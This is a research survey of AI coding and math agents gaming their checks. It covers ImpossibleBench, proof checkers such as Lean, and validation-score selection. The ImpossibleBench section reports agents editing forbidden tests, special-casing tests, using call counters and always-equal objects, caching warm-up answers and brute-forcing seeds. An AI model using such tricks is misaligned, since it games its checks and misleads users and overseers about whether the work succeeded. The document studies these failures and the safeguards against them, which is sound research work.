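*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests whether agents that can't pass honestly will fail or find another way to pass. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the specification. The *one-off* version changes one expected result, so a test that required $f(2) = 4$ now requires $f(2) = 5$. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so no ordinary function can pass both. Agents were instructed to follow the specification and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The ideal score is therefore zero, since a pass means the agent took a shortcut.

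GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass. An agent could satisfy contradictory tests by counting how often the function had run and returning 4 the first time and 5 the second. Another trick was to return an object that compares as equal to any value.

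These rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because honest work could not pass any of these tasks. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The experiments are more useful for comparing safeguards:

- **Instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench they made much less difference, with 54% under the strict instructions and 66% under looser ones.
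- **Access.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss and stopped the editing, but not the other tricks.
- **Feedback.** Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.
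- **A way out.** When agents could end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

The last result suggests that some of the cheating occurred because agents had to keep submitting after they failed. An option to stop is easy to add, and it also helps when a supplied test is wrong by accident.

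### Supplied tests that reject good work

Real test suites contain accidental versions of the one-off change. The OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified mentioned earlier found flawed tests in 82 of the tasks it sampled, or 59.4%. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit sampled only tasks that a model had struggled with, and flawed tests make a task harder to pass. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, but the true share could be higher, since the other 362 tasks were not in the sample.

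If a test rejects correct work, an agent that passes it may have guessed what the test required, remembered the project's real fix or found it online. So high scores on a benchmark with such tests are partly suspicious for the same reason as in *ImpossibleBench*. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched records of agents' runs for shortcuts of this kind and found score-relevant ones in 23 of 106 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of 130 on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. In one SWE-bench Pro run, public information about the project's history revealed the fix.

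Shao and colleagues selected these runs because they looked suspicious, so the shares (21.7% and 10.8%) don't estimate how common shortcuts are on either benchmark. A model judge made the attributions. On 53 hand-labelled runs from a science benchmark, it identified 29 of the 38 real cases and wrongly flagged two other runs.

Scoring programs can also reject good work because of an ordinary bug. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose held-out scoring script crashed on every test case if a single one failed, so a nearly perfect solution would have looked like a complete failure. The agent, which was rewriting its own code to do better research, added a patch so that one failed case no longer affected the others. The repair was legitimate, but an agent that can repair its evaluation can usually also weaken it, so it is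 safer for the agent to report the bug and someone else to fix it.

### Checks at a finite number of points

Numerical checkers often test a condition at only a few points when it must hold at infinitely many. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reports that the system sometimes exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding real solutions. One cause was a checker that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points.

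Suppose a search has to find a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible area under its curve. No valid function can have an area below zero. The checker tests the function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider

$$f(x) = 1 - c \sin^2(10\pi x).$$

The sine is zero at all eleven points, so the checker computes a value of 1 at each and accepts the function, whatever the value of $c$. Halfway between the points, the function equals $1 - c$. With $c = 4$, it drops to −3 there, and the area is −1. Increasing $c$ lowers the area without limit, so the proxy score can keep improving while the function gets further from a valid answer.

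A finer grid alone does not solve this, because the search can make the curve oscillate faster. A safe check needs to limit how far the function can fall between two points. If its slope never exceeds $L$ in either direction and the points are a distance $h$ apart, every $x$ lies within $h/2$ of a tested point. The function therefore can't fall more than $Lh/2$ below the lowest tested value. It is enough to require

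$$\min_i f(x_i) \ge \frac{Lh}{2}.$$

For $c = 4$ the steepest slope is about 126, so $Lh/2$ is about 6.3. The lowest tested value is 1, so the check rejects the function.

This check never accepts a function that is negative somewhere, but it can reject one that isn't. With $c = 0.9$ the function never falls below 0.1, yet it fails the check because $Lh/2$ is about 1.4. Reducing the distance between points to 0.005 lowers $Lh/2$ to about 0.07, and the function passes. Checking more closely spaced points therefore reduces false fails but takes more computation.

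### Approximate search and exact certification

*AlphaEvolve* also contributed to a result in which such errors could not mislead anyone. The number of operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and nobody knows the smallest possible exponent $\omega$. The usual school method gives 3. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best proven upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. A minor numerical error could have produced an improvement this small.

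An earlier theorem turns the problem into a search. It states that any set of parameters that meets certain conditions proves an upper bound $\Omega$ on the exponent. With the settings used here, the main condition is

$$E + M\,\Omega \ge 8 \log_2 7,$$

where $E$ and $M$ are quantities calculated from the parameters. The search adjusted nearly 7 million parameters in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the search program to find better parameters, and each trial took about five hours on one graphics processor. AlphaEvolve accounted for about 40% of the total improvement.

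Dupont and colleagues rounded the final parameters to fractions and recalculated everything in exact arithmetic instead of relying on the search's own figure. Logarithms such as $\log_2 7 = 2.80735\ldots$ are not fractions in general, so the researchers replaced each one with a fraction that makes the condition harder to meet, such as 2.8074 for $\log_2 7$ on the right side. If the condition holds with the right side slightly too high and the left side slightly too low, it also holds for the true values. One part of $E$, the largest entropy that a distribution can have under certain constraints, has no formula, so they used a calculated upper limit, which can only make $E$ smaller.

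A mistake in the search could waste computing time but could not make the bound false. The result still depends on the theorem and the verification program, whose code the researchers had not yet released when they announced the bound.

### Speed measured on a fixed input

Performance has no such certificate because it has to be measured. A program's first few runs are often slow, so timing benchmarks usually run it a few times as a warm-up before starting the clock. Shao and colleagues built a test case in which the warm-up and the timed run used the same inputs. An agent stored the answers during the warm-up, so the timed run measured only how long it took to look them up, about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing earlier answers is an ordinary programming technique, so someone who read only the submitted code might see nothing wrong.

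New inputs after the warm-up would prevent this, provided the agent can't predict them. In another of their test cases, an agent had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A visible number, the *seed*, determined all the apparent randomness. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round, then picked the best option every time.

Even an accurate measurement on new inputs may not show whether a program helps in actual use. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up *GPU kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. By their measure, the original agent had hacked the reward in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The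 agent that had rewritten its own code did so in 32%, and a version built by human engineers did so in 39%. The last two differ by only three combinations. Some of these cases may be honest errors, because a kernel can be fast alone but slower when it competes with other operations for memory.

### A quick proxy for the search and a strict check for acceptance

The matrix result follows the earlier suggestion to use a quick proxy for the search and a slower, more accurate check for the final choice. The quick proxy should also reward partial progress. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs would give no credit for a near miss, so the researchers scored the distances between the cylinders instead, and the search was faster and more successful. Errors in either direction are acceptable in a score like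 this, because it doesn't decide which result is finally accepted.

The acceptance check should be strict about false passes, and it should also test the work as people will use it. It should test the table library with a new application that uses only the library, and a kernel in a real training program with new inputs.

The number of candidates that reach the acceptance check also matters. If the search passes on only its winner and that winner is an exploit, the check prevents harm but leaves the user with nothing. In the earlier example, where 1% of candidates are exploits that outscore everything else, a pool of 1,000 contains about ten exploits. A shortlist of ten might therefore contain only exploits, while a shortlist of 30 would almost certainly include good candidates. In the C compiler case, a held-out check on the saved versions would have found the real compiler.

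If every candidate fails, the agent needs feedback that doesn't turn the acceptance check into another proxy. Sion and April propose that the verifier return only a *counterexample* (an input, the program's behaviour on it and the requirement that behaviour violates). The agent never sees the test code. They also limit the number of rounds, after which any requirement that still fails is reported as a failure. An agent could still write code that handles only the returned example, so the verifier must rerun all its tests after every repair.

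The strict check also covers only the conditions somebody wrote down. Dupont and colleagues could rely on their check because a theorem connects its conditions to the exponent they wanted to bound. Software developers rarely have such a theorem, so their acceptance check is usually a second test suite, which may omit something users need.

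## Proof checkers and the question of whether the right statement was proved

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a test suite tries only a finite number, and a computer can check every step of the proof. If an agent's proof passes this check, it is almost certainly valid, but the statement it proves may not be the one the user wanted.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language for writing definitions, mathematical statements and proofs. Many projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of standard mathematics. Lean translates each proof into elementary steps, and a small program, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts came before it, so an agent can search without limit for a proof of a fixed statement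 without making a pass less trustworthy. Very few proxies have this property.

A proof can pass the checker even if the agent assumed what it had to prove. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is useful in unfinished work, and declare any statement to be an axiom. A careful check therefore lists the axioms a proof depends on and allows only the standard ones. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that hid the usual warning about an incomplete proof. The bug affected at least three of the successes claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs.

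Lean can also accept a complete proof of a useless answer. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for all real numbers $x$ with $x^2 = 4$. An agent can answer "the set of all $x$ with $x^2 = 4$", and Lean will accept a proof that this is correct, although the agent has only restated the problem.

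The check also doesn't cover any explanation that comes with the proof. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted an informal proof and Aristotle, Harmonic's automated prover, produced a formal one. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only after Aristotle had finished: one construction had to send different inputs to different outputs, but didn't. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked, so the formal proof's validity was not evidence that the draft was correct.

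### One theorem in three versions

A standard theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, write this theorem in Lean in three ways. In ordinary notation, with $K$ a compact set and $f$ a continuous function on it, they are:

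| Version | Formal statement | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If $K$ is non-empty, then $\exists x \in K\ \forall y \in K:\ f(y) \le f(x)$ | Yes, and the proof takes real work |
| "Non-empty" omitted | $\exists x \in K\ \forall y \in K:\ f(y) \le f(x)$ | No |
| Quantifiers reversed | If $K$ is non-empty, then $\forall y \in K\ \exists x \in K:\ f(y) \le f(x)$ | Yes, trivially |

All three *compile*, which means that Lean accepts them as well-formed statements. The version without "non-empty" is false because the empty set is compact but contains no point where $f$ could be largest. The English sentence also omits this condition, because mathematicians take it for granted. A word-for-word translation is therefore false, and a faithful one has to add the condition.

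The faithful version claims that a single point $x$ satisfies $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$. The reversed version allows a different $x$ for each $y$, so choosing $x = y$ proves it, since $f(y) \le f(y)$. This proof uses neither continuity nor compactness, and it works even for $f(x) = x$ on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where $f$ has no maximum because the interval always contains a larger number.

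An agent can't prove the false version, so it wastes effort until someone suspects the statement is wrong. But the reversed version has a one-line proof, which the checker accepts. If an agent is allowed to choose or revise the statement as well as the proof, a search for anything that passes will favour mistakes that make the statement easy to prove.

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which have become a popular test for AI systems. In November 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 in Lean without human help. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, Bloom replied that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which turned out to be about as hard as a competition problem. The proof appears to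 have no bearing on the harder version, which comes from the original paper.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation, but Bloom considered the Lean statement a correct version of a question Erdős had asked in at least one published source. On Bloom's account, the doubt is about what Erdős meant. Erdős may have miswritten the problem when he repeated it in 1997, although Bloom called this pure speculation.

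According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle had a proof, based on an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem was vague from the start, and the website's wording at the time left it uncertain which question the proof had to answer. Two days later, after a further response from GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof, which the paper treats as a full solution.

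Partial answers cause similar trouble. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which came from seven problems. Four were clearly settled. Two remain open because the agent had resolved only some of the parts or a variant. The last depended on the definition of "density". The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

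Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems that the website listed as open. A model that read the answers in ordinary language, not Lean, narrowed these to 212 candidates. Mathematicians graded 200 of them and found the other 12 too ambiguous to grade.

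| Grade | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct as stated, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 wrong answers and accepted the 63 correct ones. This would have raised the share of accepted answers that correctly answered the intended question from 6.5% to 21% (13 of 63), but the other 50 accepted proofs would still have been useless.

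Some of the 50 mismatches came from copying errors or omissions, on the website or in Erdős's papers. More often, Aletheia used a different, valid meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the website's conventions. Problem 75 was harder to diagnose. The website had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, and Aletheia had solved it correctly, but outside experts pointed out that the paper's wording was flawed.

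Eight of the 13 useful answers were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues spent more effort finding earlier solutions and establishing the intended question than checking the mathematics, and a proof checker would not have helped with the first two tasks.

Such mismatches are more common among the problems an agent solves than among those it attempts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems have a flaw that makes them easy, and an agent solves 80% of those but only 1% of the rest. It solves 40 flawed problems and about 10 sound ones, so about 80% of its proofs answer an unintended question, although only 5% of the problems are flawed. An agent that attempts more problems finds more flaws, as drawing more candidates finds rare exploits.

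### Why Epoch requires Lean proofs

Despite these cases, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, decided that formal proofs were worth the trouble when it built FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An agent passes only by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom compare this with benchmarks that ask for an object, such as a graph or a formula, and test it with a program. Most open problems ask for a general proof, so they don't fit that format. The tests can also accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches a known number to high precision, which is strong evidence but not proof, and it needs a model judge to reject formulas that hard-code the number. FrontierMath: Open Problems dropped two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs might have missed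 correct solutions. Its organisers estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, so no agent could pass them.

Human referees can read any proof, but their judgements vary and someone has to repeat the work for every new system. In First Proof, another benchmark, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions. A Lean check is easy to repeat. An agent can also get credit for disproving a conjecture.

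The main disadvantage of a proof checker is false fails. An agent may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, perhaps because Mathlib lacks a standard result that the argument needs. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures in the main run, with one attempt at each and a budget of $300 per attempt, and four other models resolved none. These scores may therefore underestimate how much mathematics the models can do.

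The formal statements still needed human judgement. Fifty came from an open-source library, and a model wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed each of those 18, and where a problem had several readings, he chose the one that best captured its spirit. A pass shows that an agent settled the problem as Bloom read it, and his reading is probably as close to Erdős's intention as anyone can get.

### How often the formal statement is wrong

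*Autoformalisation* is the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language by a machine. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such translations are faithful, using 227 statements from university textbooks. They built an agent around GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions, read Lean's error messages and revise its work. Its translations compiled for 198 statements (87.2%). Two model judges accepted 131 of these as faithful (57.7% of all 227), and three human reviewers then examined the other 67. A majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors and considered 13 faithful. At least 27% of the translations that compiled were therefore wrong.

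The agent's statements compiled more often mostly because it had access to Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional statements that compiled failed the faithfulness test. Compiling is itself a proxy, and an agent can remove an error message by changing what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. As judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it had no tools. It rejected 54 of the newer models' statements that compiled, but a further review found only four real errors among them, about 1% of all the translations those models attempted. This figure leaves out any errors that GPT-5.2 missed. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it partly judged its own work.

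Mohammad and Sheikh report an error rate of 19.4% for another system, but their paper is weak evidence. They attribute the same result to one error-detection method in the abstract and to a different one in the table.

Single textbook statements are also easier than a whole theory, where each definition depends on others. For *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) turned a logic textbook into Lean and used it to test 17 models. The best scored only 20.3% on translation tasks, although this test was stricter because translations had to be equivalent to a reference version.

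Mistakes also occur in the statements that researchers use to test provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and found 4,833 possible problems, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. These totals don't give an error rate, because they count copies of the same benchmark separately and most of the findings are only warnings. Half of the 398 were axioms in a single benchmark.

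Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a value, so $2/0$ is 0 and, on the natural numbers, $2 - 3$ is 0. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else for certain inputs.

Other faults came from contradictory assumptions. The Lean version of one problem, about the smallest period of a repeating word, required that no smaller number be a period. But zero counts as a period under the formal definition, so nothing could satisfy this assumption. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could "solve" the problem without using the rest of it.

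Some faults in benchmark statements raise provers' scores and others lower them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of them before the correction; afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. Scores fell when they tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark in which some statements had been too weak. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and its overall score may look reasonable because their effects partly cancel out.

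### Fixing the statement and isolating the check

An agent should not be able to change the statement while it searches for a proof. In early experiments described in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026), even strong agents often wrote a wrong definition deep inside a project, which changed the meaning of every theorem that relied on it. Pegden's system, Trellis, therefore settles the statements and definitions first. It identifies the definitions that affect the main theorems and shows them to a person for approval. After that, agents can't change them without a new review.

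A proof checker greatly reduces how much a person has to read. Trellis formalised a 2026 paper on Ramsey numbers in about two days and produced 12,854 lines of Lean. For the paper's main theorem, a person had to approve only the statement and two definitions. The other lines can't change what the theorem means, and Lean's kernel checks whether they prove it.

Trellis also checks all proofs in an environment that the agents cannot reach. FrontierMath Erdős does the same with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Only the text of the agent's proof leaves its workspace, so tampering with the local copy of Lean or Mathlib does not affect the check. Comparator requires the statement, and every definition it depends on, to be identical to a trusted copy. It allows only the three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users still have to trust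 the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment, but an agent can no longer pass by redefining a term or leaving a gap. These checks would not catch an error in the trusted copy itself.

Human approval is fallible too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the cases in one sample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a statement about linear maps as faulty because it omits a condition they consider essential, that a vector space is finite-dimensional. But the result holds for every vector space, so the statement is still true without the condition, and more general.

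Careful review can also be slow. The team that formalised the logic textbook spent about six person-months on it and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Models can reduce the work by flagging suspicious statements, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of problems with known faults, it found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

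### Counterexamples and contradictory answers

An agent can test a statement by trying to disprove it. This works well for false statements because one counterexample is enough. For example, the empty set refutes the version of the maximum theorem that omits "non-empty". *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the prover found four false exercises in a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao and gave a counterexample to each.

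A statement that is true but means the wrong thing, like the version with reversed quantifiers, has no counterexample. An agent can instead test whether the assumptions contradict each other, or whether the proof still works without one of them. If a proof of the maximum theorem never uses continuity, something is probably wrong. An unused assumption is only a hint, though, because correct theorems sometimes include unnecessary ones, as Aristotle found in two exercises in Tao's book.

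A failed search doesn't establish that the statement is sound either. The logic textbook has a rule for concluding that every object has a property after proving it for an arbitrary $x$. One condition is that no remaining assumption may mention $x$. An agent left out this condition, so its version of the rule would let someone assume that $x$ is even and conclude that every number is even. The checks at the time missed the error. Later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Someone had to trace the problem back to the missing condition.

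Lin and colleagues use another test for formal statements of problems that have exactly one answer. They leave a gap for the answer in the statement and try to prove it with different values. In one problem, 12 sweets are shared so that each child gets 4, and the task is to find the number of children, which is 3. The formal version omitted the condition that each child gets 4 and required only that the number of children divide 12. Lean accepted a proof for 3 and another for 6. Because the problem has only one answer, the formal statement had to be wrong.

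This test flagged 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements, and 6.1% of the statements from three open models. Two other models checked the 225 flagged statements from the open models, and both classified 187 as unfaithful. They initially classified another 17 as faithful, but changed that classification when told that two answers had passed.

Passing the test doesn't show that a statement is faithful, because a wrong statement may allow only one answer, and a prover may fail to find a second. In the main experiment with the open models, the provers proved at least one answer for only 46% of the statements, so the true error rate could be much higher than the measured one. The test also doesn't apply to problems with several correct answers, or to ordinary theorems that have no answer to fill in.

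### Verified software

A proof checker removes the need for anyone to judge the proof, but someone still has to judge whether the statement is a good proxy for the real goal. The same is true of verified software. A developer writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do, and a checker confirms that the program meets it for every input. This removes the risk that the program fails on a case nobody tested, but only for behaviour that the specification covers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, needed extensive revision to make its specifications match its intended behaviour.

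In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, which can cause such an error. Suppose a bank requires each withdrawal to reduce the balance by the amount paid out. The developer uses natural numbers because balances must never be negative, and specifies that the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount. A program that pays £50 from an account holding £20 and sets the balance to zero meets this specification, since $20 - 50 = 0$, so the proof is valid even though the bank loses £30.

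Tests can check the specification itself. The developer can take a few cases with known answers and confirm that the specification accepts the right result and rejects a wrong one. The specification above accepts the payment of £50, which should fail. For the sorting function, the specification should reject an empty output when the input is 3, 1, 2.

A specification is too weak if two programs meet it but behave differently where the users want only one behaviour. An agent can look for such a pair before it writes the final program. If it finds one, the users must decide which behaviour they want, because the agent may have misread the requirement.

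## Experiments scored by validation data, small trials and surrogate models

Experiments can seldom be checked as exactly as formal proofs. If an agent builds a model to predict house prices, the user cares how well it predicts future sales, but the agent can only test it on past ones. Some experiments are too large to run in full or need a laboratory, so the agent relies on a smaller trial or on another model's prediction of the result.

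### Searching with a validation score

An agent usually judges a model by its *validation score*, which is the model's score on labelled examples held out of training. MLE-bench tests agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. The agent gets labelled training data and unlabelled test examples. The benchmark ranks the agent's predictions for the test examples against those of the human entrants, but the agent never sees its test score.

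In a typical search, an agent first writes and runs a program that trains a model, then records the validation score. The system then picks an earlier program, usually one with a high score, and has an agent revise it or combine it with another. When time runs out, the system submits the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

The validation score therefore determines both which programs to build on and which one to submit. If it leads to the wrong submission, researchers can measure the loss afterwards by comparing that program's test score with those of the other saved programs. Building on the wrong programs may also mean that better ones are never written, and comparing saved programs can't reveal that loss.

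*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. No realistic selection rule could recover all of that gain, because test scores also contain luck. Suppose 20 programs all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on 2,000 test examples. The highest scorer will get about 81.7%, so choosing by test score seems to gain 1.7 points even though the programs are equally good.

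### Fixed splits and outside scoring

In earlier systems, agents chose their own validation examples, often different ones for each attempt, and reported their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues built AIRA₂ so that agents do neither. They split the labelled data once, before the search, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring programs and the last 10% only for choosing the final submission. Agents see only the training labels. A separate process scores each program and returns only the score. The researchers call this *Hidden Consistent Evaluation*.

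They compared it with the older arrangement on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with eight GPUs and up to 72 hours per run. The table shows the average percentile rank, where 100 is first place among the human entrants and 0 is last.

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents choose splits and report scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed hidden splits, outside scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

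The paper reports a gain of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although these averages imply 15.0 and 19.7. By either set of figures, the gain is large and grows with the length of the search, even though the final models never trained on the 20% of the data that the system held back.

The self-scoring agents gained almost nothing between 24 and 72 hours of search. Their average rank fell by half a point, with a standard error of more than 4 points, and the share of runs that won a medal rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe these agents as peaking early and then declining, but the averages show a stall more than a decline.

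### Noise or memorised data?

Earlier researchers blamed the decline on overfitting, in which a long search finds programs that suit the validation examples but do no better on new ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that inconsistent evaluation caused the decline.

Consistency matters because scoring programs on different examples adds noise to the comparison. Suppose one program is right 81% of the time and another 80%, and each is scored on its own random set of 500 examples. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the worse program scores higher about 35% of the time. Now suppose both are scored on the same 500 examples, and exactly one is right on 5% of the examples. On the other 95%, they succeed or fail together, so those examples don't affect the difference between their scores. The standard error falls to about 1 point, and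 the worse program scores higher only about 16% of the time.

This is regressional error, and with changing splits it affects every comparison in the search. A program that scores well by chance gets submitted or becomes the basis for later ones. Bugs can do more lasting damage. In some runs, faulty scoring code gave a program a perfect validation score regardless of the data, and after that no correctly scored program could replace it as the top program.

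A fixed split also carries a risk: the search can adapt more easily to the examples because every program is scored on the same ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that when AIRA₂'s submission was chosen by search score, test results kept improving as the search went on, whereas such adaptation would have made them worsen. Choosing by the untouched 10% instead made little difference. The chosen program scored about 4 percentile points below the candidate with the best test score.

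This is good evidence that AIRA₂ did not overfit its hidden examples within 72 hours. It is weaker evidence of what went wrong in the older systems, because the new protocol fixed the splits, hid the labels and stopped agents from scoring themselves all at once. An agent that can see the validation labels can train on them or tune its model to them, and hiding the labels would prevent that too.

Two further experiments could separate the explanations. The first would keep the splits fixed and the scoring in an outside process, but let agents see the validation labels. If the decline returned, memorised data would be a likely cause. The second would hide the labels but give each program a new random split. If the decline returned, the changing splits would be enough to explain it. Longer searches could also provide evidence against the noise account, if programs chosen by the search score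 began to perform worse than those chosen by the untouched examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues allow that real overfitting may appear once agents have more compute.

### The selection gap in newer agents

Better agents reduce the gap in some set-ups but not in others. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours on MLE-bench competitions and compared the program each system chose by its own validation score with the one that had the best test score. The chosen program fell 6.8 percentile points short when the system made repeated attempts with no memory of earlier ones, but only 1.9 points short when a single agent worked in one 24-hour session.

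Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the single agent's scores are comparable to each other because it reuses the same validation code throughout. This explanation fits the AIRA₂ account, but they did not isolate its effect. Independent attempts may also produce more varied programs, which would make a poor choice among them more harmful.

They then let several agents work in parallel on 14 of the competitions.

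| Set-up | Program chosen by validation score | Best program by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three separate sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Running three separate sessions raised the best available result by 2.5 points but the submitted result by only 1.3, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that neither gain is certain. When the sessions could exchange messages, the best available program was about as good as with one session, but the chosen one was much worse. The cause is unclear. Extra search improves the submitted result only to the extent that selection picks the better programs it finds. When several agents each do their own validation, it makes sense to rescore all their saved programs on one common set of examples before choosing.

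### Compression as a test of overfitting

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose a way to check whether an agent's high validation score comes from overfitting without using up the test data. They test how briefly the winning method can be described. A good method is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model, an optimiser and a batch size. The quirks of thousands of validation examples don't fit into a short description, so a method that has one is unlikely to have overfitted to them.

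The test uses three agents, all running Claude Opus. An *explorer* searches for a good model using validation scores. A *compressor* reads the record of the search and describes the method in a fixed number of tokens (word fragments). A *reproducer* then builds a model from that description and the training data. It has no access to the validation data or the explorer's code, so information about the validation data can reach it only through the description. If the reproducer does about as well as the explorer, the gain probably came from the method.

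Bertran and colleagues tried this on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducer matched the explorer to within 5% at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score. Without a description, the reproducer only got as far as the explorer's first attempt. On the language modelling task, 16 tokens were enough but 8 were not.

They also restricted the explorer's feedback to one bit per submission, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. Limiting feedback can slow honest work, but on all eight datasets this explorer did at least as well on held-out data as one that saw full scores.

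One-bit feedback also gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the validation data can influence the final model only by selecting one of $M$ possible messages, fixed in advance. With $n$ validation examples and probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error rate on the validation data then differs from the true error rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

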